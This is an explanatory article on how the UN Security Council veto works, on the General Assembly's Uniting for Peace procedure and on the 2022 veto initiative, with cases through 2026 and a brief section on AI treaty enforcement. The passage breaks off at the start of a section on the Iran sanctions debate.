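# Uniting for Peace and General Assembly action when the Security Council is deadlocked

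## Why the Security Council can be blocked and what the Charter leaves to the General Assembly

Uniting for Peace is a procedure that lets the UN General Assembly take up a threat to international peace when disagreement among the Security Council's permanent members keeps the Council from acting. The Assembly created it in 1950 by Resolution 377 A. Since 2022 the Assembly has also had a standing arrangement to meet and debate after a veto. Both respond to how the UN Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, divides the work of keeping the peace. The Council has 15 members and can issue orders that every UN member must obey, but any of its five permanent members can block it with a veto. In the Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, but on peace and security the Assembly can only make recommendations.

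### How the Council votes

The five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article 23 of the Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, but the People's Republic took over the Chinese seat in October 1971, and Russia now holds the Soviet seat. The Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

The Security Council can make a procedural decision with any nine votes. On all other matters, Article 27(3) requires nine votes in favour "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five permanent members can veto a draft by voting against it. Read literally, "concurring" could mean that all five must vote yes, but the Council has long allowed a resolution to pass when a permanent member abstains, and diplomats draft with this in mind. Before a vote on 7 April 2026 about shipping through the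 Strait of Hormuz, the sponsors weakened their text several times in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, but both voted against it, as the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026).

A draft can also fail without a veto. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that had 11 votes in favour, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). The Council then voted on Russia's rival draft, which would have extended the UN peacekeeping mission there for another year. It got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. The United States did not have to use its veto because the draft was six votes short of the nine it needed (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). With neither draft adopted, the mission's mandate ran out the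 next day.

News reports sometimes say a draft resolution was vetoed when it had too few votes to pass anyway. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the United States had vetoed a Russian draft of March 2026 on the fighting in the Middle East, but only four members had voted for it, so it would have failed however the United States voted.

Article 27(3) also contains a narrow exception. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council decides under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, or on settlement through regional bodies. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers coercion, so a permanent member accused of breaking the peace may vote on whether the Council should take coercive measures against it. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, lists reviving this limited duty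 as one option for restraining the veto.

### What the Council can order

Before using coercion under Chapter VII, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms, so the finding is largely a political judgement by the states that vote for it. The Council may then make recommendations or decide on measures under Articles 41 and 42.

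Under Article 41, the Council can have states take measures short of armed force, such as cutting some or all trade with the target, breaking off diplomatic relations, and interrupting rail, sea, air, postal and radio links "and other means of communication". Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces, for instance in a blockade, if it considers that such measures have proved inadequate or would be inadequate, so it does not have to try sanctions first.

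These decisions are binding because UN members agree in Article 25 to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". This obligation applies to both the target and the states that apply the sanctions, even if a government voted against the measure or had no seat on the Council.

None of this is procedural, so a permanent member can veto the finding, the sanctions or the use of force. It can also veto the means of checking compliance. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted for an American draft to extend the mandate of the UN experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China vetoed it. The sanctions themselves stayed in force, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026).

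### The reason given in 1945

The veto was partly a response to problems with the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Any member of the League's Council could block action, which led to gridlock, and the United States never joined. At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that only the permanent members of the new organisation's council would be able to block decisions on matters of substance. According to Security Council Report, this would give the great powers a stake in the organisation's success and let each of them stop enforcement measures that might draw in its own armed forces.

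Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference, where delegates settled the text of the Charter. Some objected that giving five members a veto contradicted the sovereign equality of all members. Critics also worried that a fixed list of great powers would leave the UN unable to adapt as power shifted. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told opponents they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft.

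China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States gave their official reason for the veto in a joint statement, which France later supported. They said permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a matter as serious as international peace "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

This is an argument against making a great power act against its will. The rule adopted at San Francisco goes much further, since a permanent member can also use it to stop the Council from dealing with that member's own actions. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists many such cases. The Soviet Union vetoed drafts on Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980, each time after sending in troops. France and the United Kingdom vetoed two drafts on the Suez crisis on 30 October 1956, just before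 their own intervention began. The United States vetoed a draft on Grenada in 1983, and in 1989 it joined the United Kingdom and France in vetoing one on the US invasion of Panama. On 25 February 2022, a day after beginning its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft on the war that had 11 votes in favour.

A serious defence of this wider effect is that the veto stops the Council from ordering force against a nuclear-armed state over its objection, which would mean war between great powers. But the same vote also defeats a trade embargo or a resolution that only condemns. In law, the Council cannot impose any coercive measure on a permanent member that is willing to vote no.

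The other members also cannot remove the veto by amending the Charter on their own. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

### How often states have used it

By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, according to the count Security Council Report uses. The totals by state add up to only 318 because they leave out two vetoes cast in private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The official communiqués did not name the state responsible, but those who keep the count attribute one veto to the Soviet Union and one to the United States.

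A large share of the Soviet total has little to do with war and peace. Sievers and Daws point out in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that 60 of the 318 vetoes kept applicants out of the UN, and that 51 of those were Soviet, most of them cast before 1962. Without these membership vetoes, the gap between Moscow's and Washington's totals is much smaller.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | Without vetoes on UN membership |
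| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia (with the Soviet Union) | 155 | 104 |
| United States | 94 | 87 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 |
| China (one by the Republic of China) | 21 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 18 |

Other lists give somewhat different totals, mainly because they treat vetoed amendments differently. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of Security Council vetoes, for example, omits one vetoed amendment from December 2023 and two from February 2025.

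The five permanent members' use of the veto has changed over time. The Soviet Union vetoed often in the UN's first two decades, while the United States did not cast its first veto until March 1970. France and the United Kingdom have not cast one since the vote on Panama in December 1989. China had rarely used the veto, but from 2007 through 2025 it cast 16, all alongside Russia. Vetoes were few in the 1990s but later became more frequent again, with 47 vetoes on 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the previous 25 years.

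Permanent members cast at least five more vetoes in 2026, on three drafts. China and Russia vetoed the Hormuz draft in April and the draft on the Iran experts in September, and Russia alone vetoed the Western Sahara draft at the end of October. Each draft had 11 votes in favour. That brings the all-time count to at least 325 vetoes on 267 proposals.

These figures leave out drafts that never reached a vote. In the spring of 2026, Bahrain and the United States had a draft ready on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, apparently co-sponsored by 138 UN members. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they never put it to a vote because China and Russia had voiced concerns and would probably have vetoed it. In the first half of that year, the Council did not vote on any drafts about Ukraine, the Occupied Palestinian Territory, Myanmar or Sudan, so a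 low number of vetoes can mean that states have stopped trying to pass resolutions.

### What the Charter leaves to the Assembly

The Assembly has very wide powers of discussion. Article 10 allows it to discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it to member states, the Council or both. Article 11(1) allows it to consider general principles of cooperation in keeping the peace, including "the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments". Article 14 allows it to recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, "regardless of origin", that it thinks likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations, including situations arising from a violation of the Charter's purposes and principles.

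In Article 24, the members give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, but the Charter's wording makes it hard to read this as exclusive responsibility. "Primary" suggests that another body has some responsibility too. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions on it, which would be pointless if the Assembly had no power to make them. Article 18 also sets the majority required for the Assembly's "recommendations with respect to the maintenance of international peace and security" at two-thirds of the members present and voting, or 129 votes if all 193 states vote yes or no.

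The Charter is better read as giving both the Security Council and the General Assembly a role in international peace and security, but with different powers. Article 11(2) reserves some of these powers to the Council by requiring the Assembly to refer to it any question on which "action" is necessary. Governments and lawyers have long disagreed about what "action" covers, but it plainly includes coercion under Chapter VII.

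The General Assembly can make binding decisions on some of the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget, but otherwise it acts through recommendations, which ask states to do something without obliging them. The arms embargo against South Africa shows the difference. On 31 October 1977, France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed three Security Council drafts on South Africa. Four days later they let the Council adopt Resolution 418, which imposed a mandatory arms embargo. From then on, a government that allowed rifles to be shipped to Pretoria was in breach of its duty under Article 25, even if it opposed the embargo. If the Assembly had adopted the same text, it would have been only a request. A government that refused might have faced political consequences, but it would not have broken the Charter merely by continuing to sell arms.

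The General Assembly cannot pass laws on peace and security as a parliament could. *What Is the UN General Assembly?*, by the American think tank Council on Foreign Relations, mentions the Assembly's common nickname, the "parliament of nations", which fairly describes who sits there.

### Why this matters for AI

The strongest AI models that the public can use come from American companies, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the leading Chinese open model was about three months behind the best closed models and the leading American open model about six. An AI agreement, meaning a treaty that limits how states and companies develop or use advanced AI, has so far only been proposed. The United States and China, the two states that such a treaty would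 most need to bind, both hold a veto in the Security Council.

If a permanent member broke an agreement restricting AI work, the Council could in principle find that the breach was a threat to the peace, because Article 39 does not limit that term to military or border matters. But the state in breach could veto the finding, along with any sanctions or monitoring panel that the other members proposed. A permanent member could also use its veto to protect an ally. Most American vetoes have protected Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. A smaller country that hosted forbidden AI work for a permanent member might hope for similar protection.

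No state has yet vetoed a draft resolution on breach of an AI treaty. The closest precedent is probably from April 2024, when, as SCProcedure records, Russia alone defeated a draft on weapons of mass destruction in outer space that 13 members supported. That draft concerned limits on a military technology rather than a particular war. In the General Assembly, Russia would have had one vote among 193 and no veto.

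## How Resolution 377 moves a case to the Assembly

### Korea and the American plan

When North Korean forces entered South Korea in June 1950, the Council was able to respond because the Soviet Union was boycotting it and could not cast a veto. Moscow was protesting that Chiang Kai-shek's government still held the Chinese seat, although the Communists had won on the mainland the year before. Soviet leaders assumed that the Council could decide nothing of substance while a permanent member stayed away. In *Uniting for Peace*, Larry Johnson (2014) says they misjudged. On 27 June the Council recommended that states help South Korea repel the attack. The Soviet delegates then returned and vetoed drafts on Korea on 6 and 12 September.

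The United States and its allies were now fighting a war in the UN's name but could not get another resolution on it through the Council. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, proposed that the Assembly take up cases that a veto had blocked. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Unión pro paz* (2008), an Assembly committee debated the American agenda item from 9 to 21 October. Canada, France, the Philippines, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay sponsored a joint draft. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The first emergency special session, in 1956, followed vetoes over Suez by two of the sponsors, France and the United Kingdom.

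Resolution 377 has three parts, and part A sets out the procedure. Part B urged the Council to conclude the agreements provided for in Article 43 of the Charter, under which states would make troops available to it, but no state has ever concluded one. Part C, which the General Assembly approved by 57 votes to none, recommended that the permanent members meet and try to settle their differences.

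### The key paragraph

The whole procedure rests on the first paragraph of part A of the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950). Almost every phrase in that paragraph affects how the procedure works.

For Resolution 377 to move a case to the Assembly, the Council must have failed to act "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members". A draft that fails because it attracts too little support does not meet this condition. Of the two drafts on Western Sahara in October 2026, only the American one would qualify, because Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft fell short of nine votes.

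The Council must also have failed "to exercise its primary responsibility" for peace and security. Soviet delegates complained in 1950 that this wording prejudged the matter against whichever state had cast the veto. Johnson has some sympathy for this complaint. A permanent member that votes no will usually say that it prevented an illegal or unwise decision, and the Charter gives it the right to veto. The resolution contains no test for telling a failure from a justified refusal, so in practice the states that call the session decide which it was.

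There must also "appear" to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 39 of the Charter lists the same three situations, but a permanent member can veto the Council's finding that one exists. Under Resolution 377 the Assembly makes the judgement, and an appearance is enough. Otherwise a permanent member that had vetoed the Council's measures could also veto the finding needed to move the case to the Assembly, which would make the procedure useless.

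If a case passes these tests, the resolution requires the Assembly to consider it "immediately", but the Assembly does not have to recommend anything. A session also does not begin automatically. The United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024), part of a handbook on Assembly practice, lists several crises in which the conditions seemed to be met but nobody used the procedure, including NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, the American intervention in Iraq in 2003 and the war in Syria from 2011.

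Under the resolution, the Assembly may recommend "collective measures", a term the resolution does not define. These may include armed force "when necessary", but only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If there is only a threat, the Assembly may recommend only measures short of force. A state that builds up a dangerous capability without attacking anyone would most naturally count as a threat, so states that wanted the Assembly to recommend force against it would first have to argue that it had already broken the peace. Whether the Assembly may lawfully recommend force even then is a separate dispute.

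### Who can call a session

The Council can send a case to the Assembly with any nine votes. The 1950 text still gives the number as seven, which was the majority required until the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965. Because the referral counts as a procedural decision, no permanent member can veto it. France and the United Kingdom voted against referring Suez in 1956, and the Soviet Union voted against referring Hungary that year, the Congo in 1960 and Afghanistan in 1980. All four cases still went to the Assembly.

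Since the Council has ten elected members, nine of them could in theory refer a case without the support of any permanent member. The Global Observatory's *1950s UN Resolution Could Break Security Council Deadlock on Syria* (2013) mentions this possibility but gives it little weight, arguing that coercive measures make no progress in practice unless at least one permanent member backs them.

The other route bypasses the Council. A majority of UN members, now 97 of 193, can demand a session, even when the Assembly is not sitting. Under the rules that Resolution 377 introduced, a single state can write to the Secretary-General, who must then poll the others by the fastest means available. The Soviet Union, which had objected to the resolution's wording in 1950, was the first to succeed by this route, in June 1967, during the crisis over the Six-Day War. Its request received 98 votes in favour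 and 3 against, with 3 abstentions. Senegal, Zimbabwe and Qatar later made the requests that led to sessions on Palestine, Namibia and East Jerusalem respectively.

### From the request to the vote

An emergency special session must open within 24 hours of the request, and the Secretary-General must give members at least 12 hours' notice. The agenda goes out with the notice, and adding an item to it requires a two-thirds vote. The full Assembly takes up the subject in plenary without first sending it to a committee. Sessions have not always kept to this timetable, but they have often opened quickly. The session on Ukraine opened on 28 February 2022, three days after Russia's veto.

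A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Abstaining members count as not voting, so a draft can pass with far fewer votes than two-thirds of the membership. If 70 states vote for a draft, 30 vote against, 80 abstain and 13 are absent, only 100 count as voting. The draft needs 67 votes and passes with 70, or 36 per cent of the membership. If the rule required two-thirds of all members, the draft would need 129 votes and would fail.

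Put another way, a draft passes if it has at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. An opponent trying to defeat the invented draft could work on three groups of states, with very different returns:

| Change in the votes | States needed to defeat the draft | New result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From yes to abstention | 11 | 59 to 30 |
| From abstention to no | 6 | 70 to 36 |
| From yes to no | 4 | 66 to 34 |

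Abstaining to avoid offending either side is therefore less neutral than it may look. If six of the 80 abstainers had voted no, the draft would have failed.

The same 70 states could not have called the session by themselves, because a request from members needs a majority of all members, or 97 states. A state that doesn't respond has the same effect as one that refuses. This can make it harder for members to open an emergency special session than to pass a resolution in it. Supporters who fall short of 97 can instead seek nine votes in the Security Council or use a session already open on the subject.

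In 1980 the Assembly began adjourning emergency special sessions instead of closing them, so they can stay open. It reconvened the seventh session, on Palestine, four times by September 1982. The tenth, on East Jerusalem and the rest of the Occupied Palestinian Territory, opened in 1997, and the eleventh, on Ukraine, in 2022. Either can resume at the request of member states, without another Security Council veto.

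### Whether a threatened veto is enough

The key paragraph of Resolution 377 does not use the word "veto" or mention a failed vote. Johnson nevertheless reads it as requiring an actual veto, meaning that a draft had enough votes to pass but failed because a permanent member voted against it. According to the United Nations University handbook, a threat to use the veto is also enough in general practice and in the view of most scholars.

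The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), a non-binding advisory opinion usually called the Wall opinion, supports Johnson. The judges described the procedure as requiring that the Council has failed to act because one or more permanent members voted against a resolution. They did not have to decide whether a threatened veto would be enough, because the United States had cast vetoes in that case.

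Past cases do little to settle whether a threatened veto is enough. Leaving aside Korea, every use of the procedure except in 1967 followed a veto. The Soviet draft that year failed because it did not get nine votes, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013). The Assembly has therefore met in emergency special session without a veto, but hardly because one was threatened.

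The question matters most when sponsors give up before a vote, as Bahrain and the United States did in 2026 with their draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. They could have requested an emergency special session immediately under the wider reading, but under Johnson's they would first have had to put the draft to a vote and let China or Russia veto it. A careful sponsor would hold the vote anyway, since it has little downside and removes the doubt.

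### How often states have used it

By Security Council Report's March 2026 count, the Council has invoked Uniting for Peace eight times and the Assembly five. The United Nations University handbook also lists eight for the Council but only four for the Assembly, probably because the two sources count Korea differently.

On 4 December 1950, after a third Soviet veto on the Korean War, six Council members asked the Assembly to take up China's intervention. The Council then dropped the item from its own agenda. The Assembly's resolution of 1 February 1951 borrowed Resolution 377's language about lack of unanimity, but neither the Council nor a majority of members had called an emergency special session. Lists differ on whether to count this as the first use of Resolution 377. Counting only emergency special sessions gives a third figure, 11, because it also omits the India–Pakistan war of 1971.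 The Council referred that case under Resolution 377 while the Assembly was already in regular session, so the Assembly dealt with it there.

| Year | Subject | Called by | Vetoes beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1951 | Korea (disputed) | Neither route | Soviet Union |
| 1956 | Suez | Council | France, United Kingdom |
| 1956 | Hungary | Council | Soviet Union |
| 1958 | Lebanon and Jordan | Council | Soviet Union |
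| 1960 | Congo | Council | Soviet Union |
| 1967 | Six-Day War | Assembly members | None |
| 1971 | India–Pakistan war | Council | Soviet Union |
| 1980 | Afghanistan | Council | Soviet Union |
| 1980 | Palestine | Assembly members | United States |
| 1981 | Namibia | Assembly members | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| 1982 | Golan Heights | Council | United States |
| 1997 | East Jerusalem and occupied Palestinian territory | Assembly members | United States |
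| 2022 | Ukraine | Council | Russia |

The route states took has depended a good deal on which permanent members they opposed. Six of the Council's eight referrals followed Soviet or Russian vetoes, while all four sessions called by Assembly members put pressure on the United States, the United Kingdom or France. No Chinese veto has led to an emergency special session. The Council made no referrals between 1982 and 2022.

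States did not open a new emergency special session in 2026, at least up to mid-November, despite three vetoed drafts. The Assembly did resume its existing Ukraine session in December 2025, for a resolution on the return of Ukrainian children, and again in February 2026, when it renewed its call for an immediate, full and unconditional ceasefire (Gaston, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, 2026). It did not resume the Palestine session during its 2025–26 year. The vetoes on Hormuz, the Iran sanctions experts and Western Sahara each led to a debate under the separate 2022 veto initiative. The Assembly held the Iran debate on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026) and the Western Sahara debate on 10 and 11 November (Gaston, *Beyond the Veto*).

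### The two bodies of 1950

The resolution, based on Acheson's plan, set a rule for calling meetings and also created two bodies, one to find out who had started a conflict and one to prepare a response.

The Peace Observation Commission had 14 members, including all five permanent members of the Council. It could send observers to any area where international tension was likely to endanger peace, but only with the consent of the state whose territory they would enter. If the Council was not dealing with the matter, the Assembly could deploy the commission by a two-thirds vote. The Assembly made real use of the commission only once, in the Balkans, where a sub-commission sent observers to Greece's northern border in the early 1950s. In 1954 Thailand asked the Council to send commission observers to its region. The Soviet Union vetoed the request, and the commission later lapsed.

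The Collective Measures Committee had 14 members, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States but not China or the Soviet Union. The Assembly asked it to study how states could act together and to report by September 1951. The Assembly also asked states to keep units in their own armed forces trained and equipped for UN service, and asked the Secretary-General to appoint a panel of military experts to advise governments. The committee reported in 1951, 1952 and 1954 and then became inactive. Its work did not lead to a standing UN force, and states today use "Uniting for Peace" to mean little more than the procedure for calling Assembly sessions.

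### Article 12 and the Wall opinion

Article 12(1) of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council "is exercising" its functions there, unless the Council asks for one. An emergency special session does not by itself remove this bar, though delegates may still discuss the case. Read strictly, the article would let a permanent member block the Council and also prevent the Assembly from making recommendations, just by keeping the item on the Council's agenda.

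In the early years, states took the rule seriously enough to work around it. For example, the Council removed the Korean item from its agenda, a procedural step that the Soviet Union could not veto. Resolution 377 offered a more general solution. If a veto has caused the Council to fail in its responsibility, one can argue that the Council is not exercising its functions and that the rule therefore no longer applies.

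Later the Assembly largely stopped waiting for either and adopted recommendations on subjects that were still on the Council's agenda. In 1968 the UN's Legal Counsel told delegates that the Assembly took "is exercising" to mean exercising at that moment. Under that reading, the Assembly could make recommendations on an item that the Council had merely left on its agenda.

The International Court of Justice considered this practice after the tenth emergency special session asked it, in December 2003, about the legal consequences of the wall Israel was building in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. One objection was that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, partly because the Council was dealing with the same conflict. The Court rejected this objection, observing that the two bodies had increasingly handled the same matters in parallel and holding that the Assembly's "accepted practice" was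 consistent with Article 12(1). It also saw nothing improper in resuming an emergency special session while the regular session was under way.

The Court also held, more narrowly, that a request for an advisory opinion is not a recommendation on a dispute in the sense of Article 12, so it did not strictly need its remarks about parallel work to decide the point. Still, an objector would now have to argue against both the Court and decades of practice. Article 12 probably still has some force when the Council is actively working on a case and close to a decision, which is usually not the situation after a veto.

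### Whether Resolution 377 is still needed

Johnson, the UN's deputy legal counsel from 2006 to 2008, argues that the resolution has mostly outlived its purpose. In 1950 the Assembly sat from mid-September to mid-December, so it needed a way to recall delegates after they went home. Now it is in session all year, with a break of only a few hours in September. The resolution also helped the Assembly act despite Article 12, but practice and the Wall opinion have done that too. It confirmed that the Assembly could recommend collective measures, but the Assembly had already asked members to recall their ambassadors from Franco's Spain in 1946, and in 1986 it urged an oil embargo on South Africa in an ordinary session. On armed force, Johnson thinks the resolution adds nothing to the right of states to defend one another against attack.

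The legal view that Resolution 377 gave the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter is hard to fault, and the United Nations University handbook agrees with it. The Assembly's response to the war in Syria is also good evidence for this view. Russia repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions on the war, and the Assembly set up a body in 2016 to collect evidence of serious crimes there and another in 2023 to look for missing people, both without invoking Resolution 377.

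The remaining benefit is procedural, and Johnson gives it little weight. Under the Assembly's ordinary rules, a new item added during a session has to wait seven days and go through a committee, unless two-thirds of those voting waive these requirements. An emergency special session skips both steps. This helps most in a sudden crisis for which the agenda has no suitable item, and less when such an item is already open, as in 1971. Since 2022, the agenda has also included a standing item on the use of the veto.

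A referral by the Council also formally records that at least nine of its members, often including some permanent ones, consider it deadlocked, which an ordinary agenda item does not do. Johnson accepts that states may want a special session to show that a crisis is not business as usual, but he treats this as a political choice, not a legal need. Governments evidently value that signal. Eight years after his article, the Council used the procedure for Ukraine although the Assembly was already sitting, and in September 2025 the Assembly committed itself to continuing to implement Uniting for Peace.

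Gaston similarly argues that the procedure often helps push the Assembly to act. This is plausible but difficult to prove, because states tend to call emergency special sessions when they already expect to have the votes. Events in 2026 suggest that sponsors matter more than procedure. After the Hormuz veto, Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, urged members to submit draft resolutions. The Assembly was in session and Article 12 was no real obstacle, but members adopted no resolution in response to the veto.

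## How the 2022 veto initiative works and what it has produced

Baerbock made that appeal at a meeting the Assembly had to hold. Resolution 76/262, usually called the veto initiative, requires the Assembly to debate after a veto, so nobody has to find nine votes in the Council or 97 member states to request a session. Liechtenstein's diplomats began work on the idea before the COVID-19 pandemic and revived it after Russia vetoed the Council's draft resolution on the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly adopted their text without a vote on 26 April.

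### From the veto to the debate

Any veto by a permanent member starts the procedure, whatever the subject. Pakistan's delegate would have preferred a clearer statement that it applied only to questions of peace and security, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution*, but the final text has no such limit. The Assembly has since debated an American veto of Palestine's application to join the UN. It has also debated two Russian vetoes of amendments to a draft resolution on Ukraine, although the Council adopted the draft itself at the same meeting.

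The President of the Assembly must convene a formal meeting within 10 working days of a veto. After the veto on the Iran sanctions experts in September 2026, the debate began on the tenth working day. The debate only has to start within this period, and it can continue for weeks if the list of speakers is long. The resolution requires a debate "on the situation as to which the veto was cast", but it does not require members to vote on anything.

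The Assembly also invites the Council to send it a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate, though it has no power to require one. The Council has sent such reports repeatedly. It submitted one a week before the 6 March 2025 debate on Ukraine, according to the United Nations' *The 60th plenary meeting of the General Assembly during its 79th session* (2025). It also reported on its failure to adopt a draft on the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, as the heading of the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) shows.

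These reports seem of limited use. The Assembly President's summaries of the debates draw on them for the date of the Council meeting, the sponsors of the draft and the vote count, all of which were already public. The Council would find it hard to agree on a fuller account of why it failed, since the state that cast the veto is one of its members.

The resolution puts the vetoing state at the top of the speakers' list for the debate but does not require it to speak. Security Council Report describes the belief that the state must explain its vote as a common misconception. Some delegates encouraged this belief on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution. Japan's delegate, for example, said that states could no longer cast a veto without giving an explanation to the whole membership. Every permanent member that had cast a veto up to March 2026 chose to speak at the debate that followed.

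### The exception for emergency special sessions

The President does not have to hold the debate if the Assembly meets in an emergency special session on the same situation. After the United States vetoed a draft resolution on a ceasefire in Gaza in November 2024, members took the matter to the tenth emergency special session instead of holding a separate veto debate. The session demanded a ceasefire the following month.

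The exception applies only if members meet in the emergency special session after the veto, so a session that is merely adjourned does not trigger it. The eleventh session, on Ukraine, met on the morning of 24 February 2025, and Russia cast its two vetoes in the Council later that day. The Assembly still held a veto debate on 6 March.

The exception probably made the resolution easier for the United States to accept. Many American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly already discussed often in its tenth emergency special session, so the new procedure would expose the United States to little new criticism.

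### Why three permanent members co-sponsored it

Eighty-three states co-sponsored the resolution, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American delegate said that a state casting a veto should be prepared to explain why the draft resolution would not have helped peace, and promised that the United States would take part in debates on its own vetoes. The British delegate said that her country would rather win votes than block action.

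Security Council Report adds some more pragmatic explanations for supporting the initiative. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, and supporting the initiative was an indirect way to draw attention to Russia's veto. France and the United Kingdom had not used their own vetoes since 1989, so they gave up very little. France also signed shortly before the meeting, after the other 26 members of the European Union had done so. These explanations are inferences, but they fit the timing well. They also fit the limits France set out at the same meeting, where its delegate said the Assembly could not become a judge of the Council or its members.

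The Assembly adopted the initiative without a vote, but several states had reservations. Brazil and the Philippines said they would have abstained in a vote, and Belarus dissociated itself from the decision. China's delegate expected procedural confusion. India objected to changing one part of how the Council works without changing the rest. Colombia, which wants to abolish the veto, thought the new procedure unnecessary because Uniting for Peace already let the Assembly act in exceptional cases. The Philippine and Thai delegates disliked the automatic trigger because it takes the decision to meet away from member states.

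That last complaint has proved only partly right. The automatic trigger removes a choice, but it also spares small states the diplomatic risk of asking for a debate on a great power's veto.

### The debates from 2022 to 2025

Security Council Report lists 13 debates up to the end of 2025. Nine followed vetoes by Russia, two of them cast together with China, and the other four followed vetoes by the United States.

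| Subject | Debates | Vetoing state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaza and Palestinian membership of the UN | January, March, April and May 2024; October 2025 | United States, except April 2024 (China and Russia) |
| North Korea | June 2022; April 2024 | China and Russia; then Russia alone |
| Aid deliveries across Syria's borders | July 2022; July 2023 | Russia |
| Sanctions on Mali | September 2023 | Russia |
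| Weapons of mass destruction in outer space | May 2024 | Russia |
| Sudan | November 2024 | Russia |
| Ukraine | March 2025 | Russia |

The debates usually draw a few dozen speakers. In April 2024, 55 delegations spoke about Russia's veto on renewing the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea (United Nations, 2024). Several pointed out that the Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years. In October 2025, 43 delegations discussed an American veto of a draft resolution on Gaza that the other 14 Council members had supported. The United States replied that the draft failed to condemn Hamas or to recognise Israel's right to defend itself (United Nations, *Summary of the 15th plenary meeting of the General Assembly*, 2025).

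Some debates have covered the rules on voting as well as the vetoed text. In March 2025 many delegations cited Article 27(3), which in limited cases requires parties to a dispute to abstain. Some argued that Russia should not have voted on the Ukraine amendments because the resolution the Council adopted that day named it as a party to the conflict. Others asked for more clarity about when the rule applies. The debate could not settle the issue, but it gave states a regular place to raise it. The other permanent members have little interest in doing so.

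### The Strait of Hormuz

The first debate of 2026 took place on 16 April, nine days after China and Russia vetoed Bahrain's draft on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Baerbock introduced it as the 21st meeting of the veto initiative, but it was the 14th debate on Security Council Report's list. She was probably counting each draft or amendment vetoed since April 2022, including those the Assembly took up in an emergency special session.

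Russia spoke first. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), the Russian delegate said the draft would have let states use vaguely defined "protective measures" as a pretext for further attacks on Iran. He compared it with the Council's 2011 resolution on Libya, which Russia believes other states interpreted too broadly. The sponsors had already removed references to Chapter VII and to "all necessary measures", the phrase the Council normally uses to authorise force, but he said this had not solved the problem. China's delegate also objected to making unauthorised military operations look legitimate.

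Both delegates also said their vetoes helped bring about the ceasefire that the United States and Iran announced shortly after the vote. The timing does not establish this. According to the Associated Press, President Trump had given Iran until that evening to reopen the strait, so both sides had an obvious reason to reach an agreement whatever happened in the Council.

Kuwait, speaking for the draft's six sponsors, replied that Bahrain had circulated six versions over nearly three weeks and postponed the vote more than once to meet other members' concerns. Kuwait also announced that the sponsors would work on a new draft. The wider membership disagreed over whether the vetoed text would have eased the crisis or made it worse, according to the Anadolu Agency's *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026). This disagreement may help explain why nobody took up Baerbock's call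 for an Assembly resolution.

### The Iran sanctions experts

The debate of 1 October on the Iran veto brought out a dispute much larger than the future of one panel of experts.

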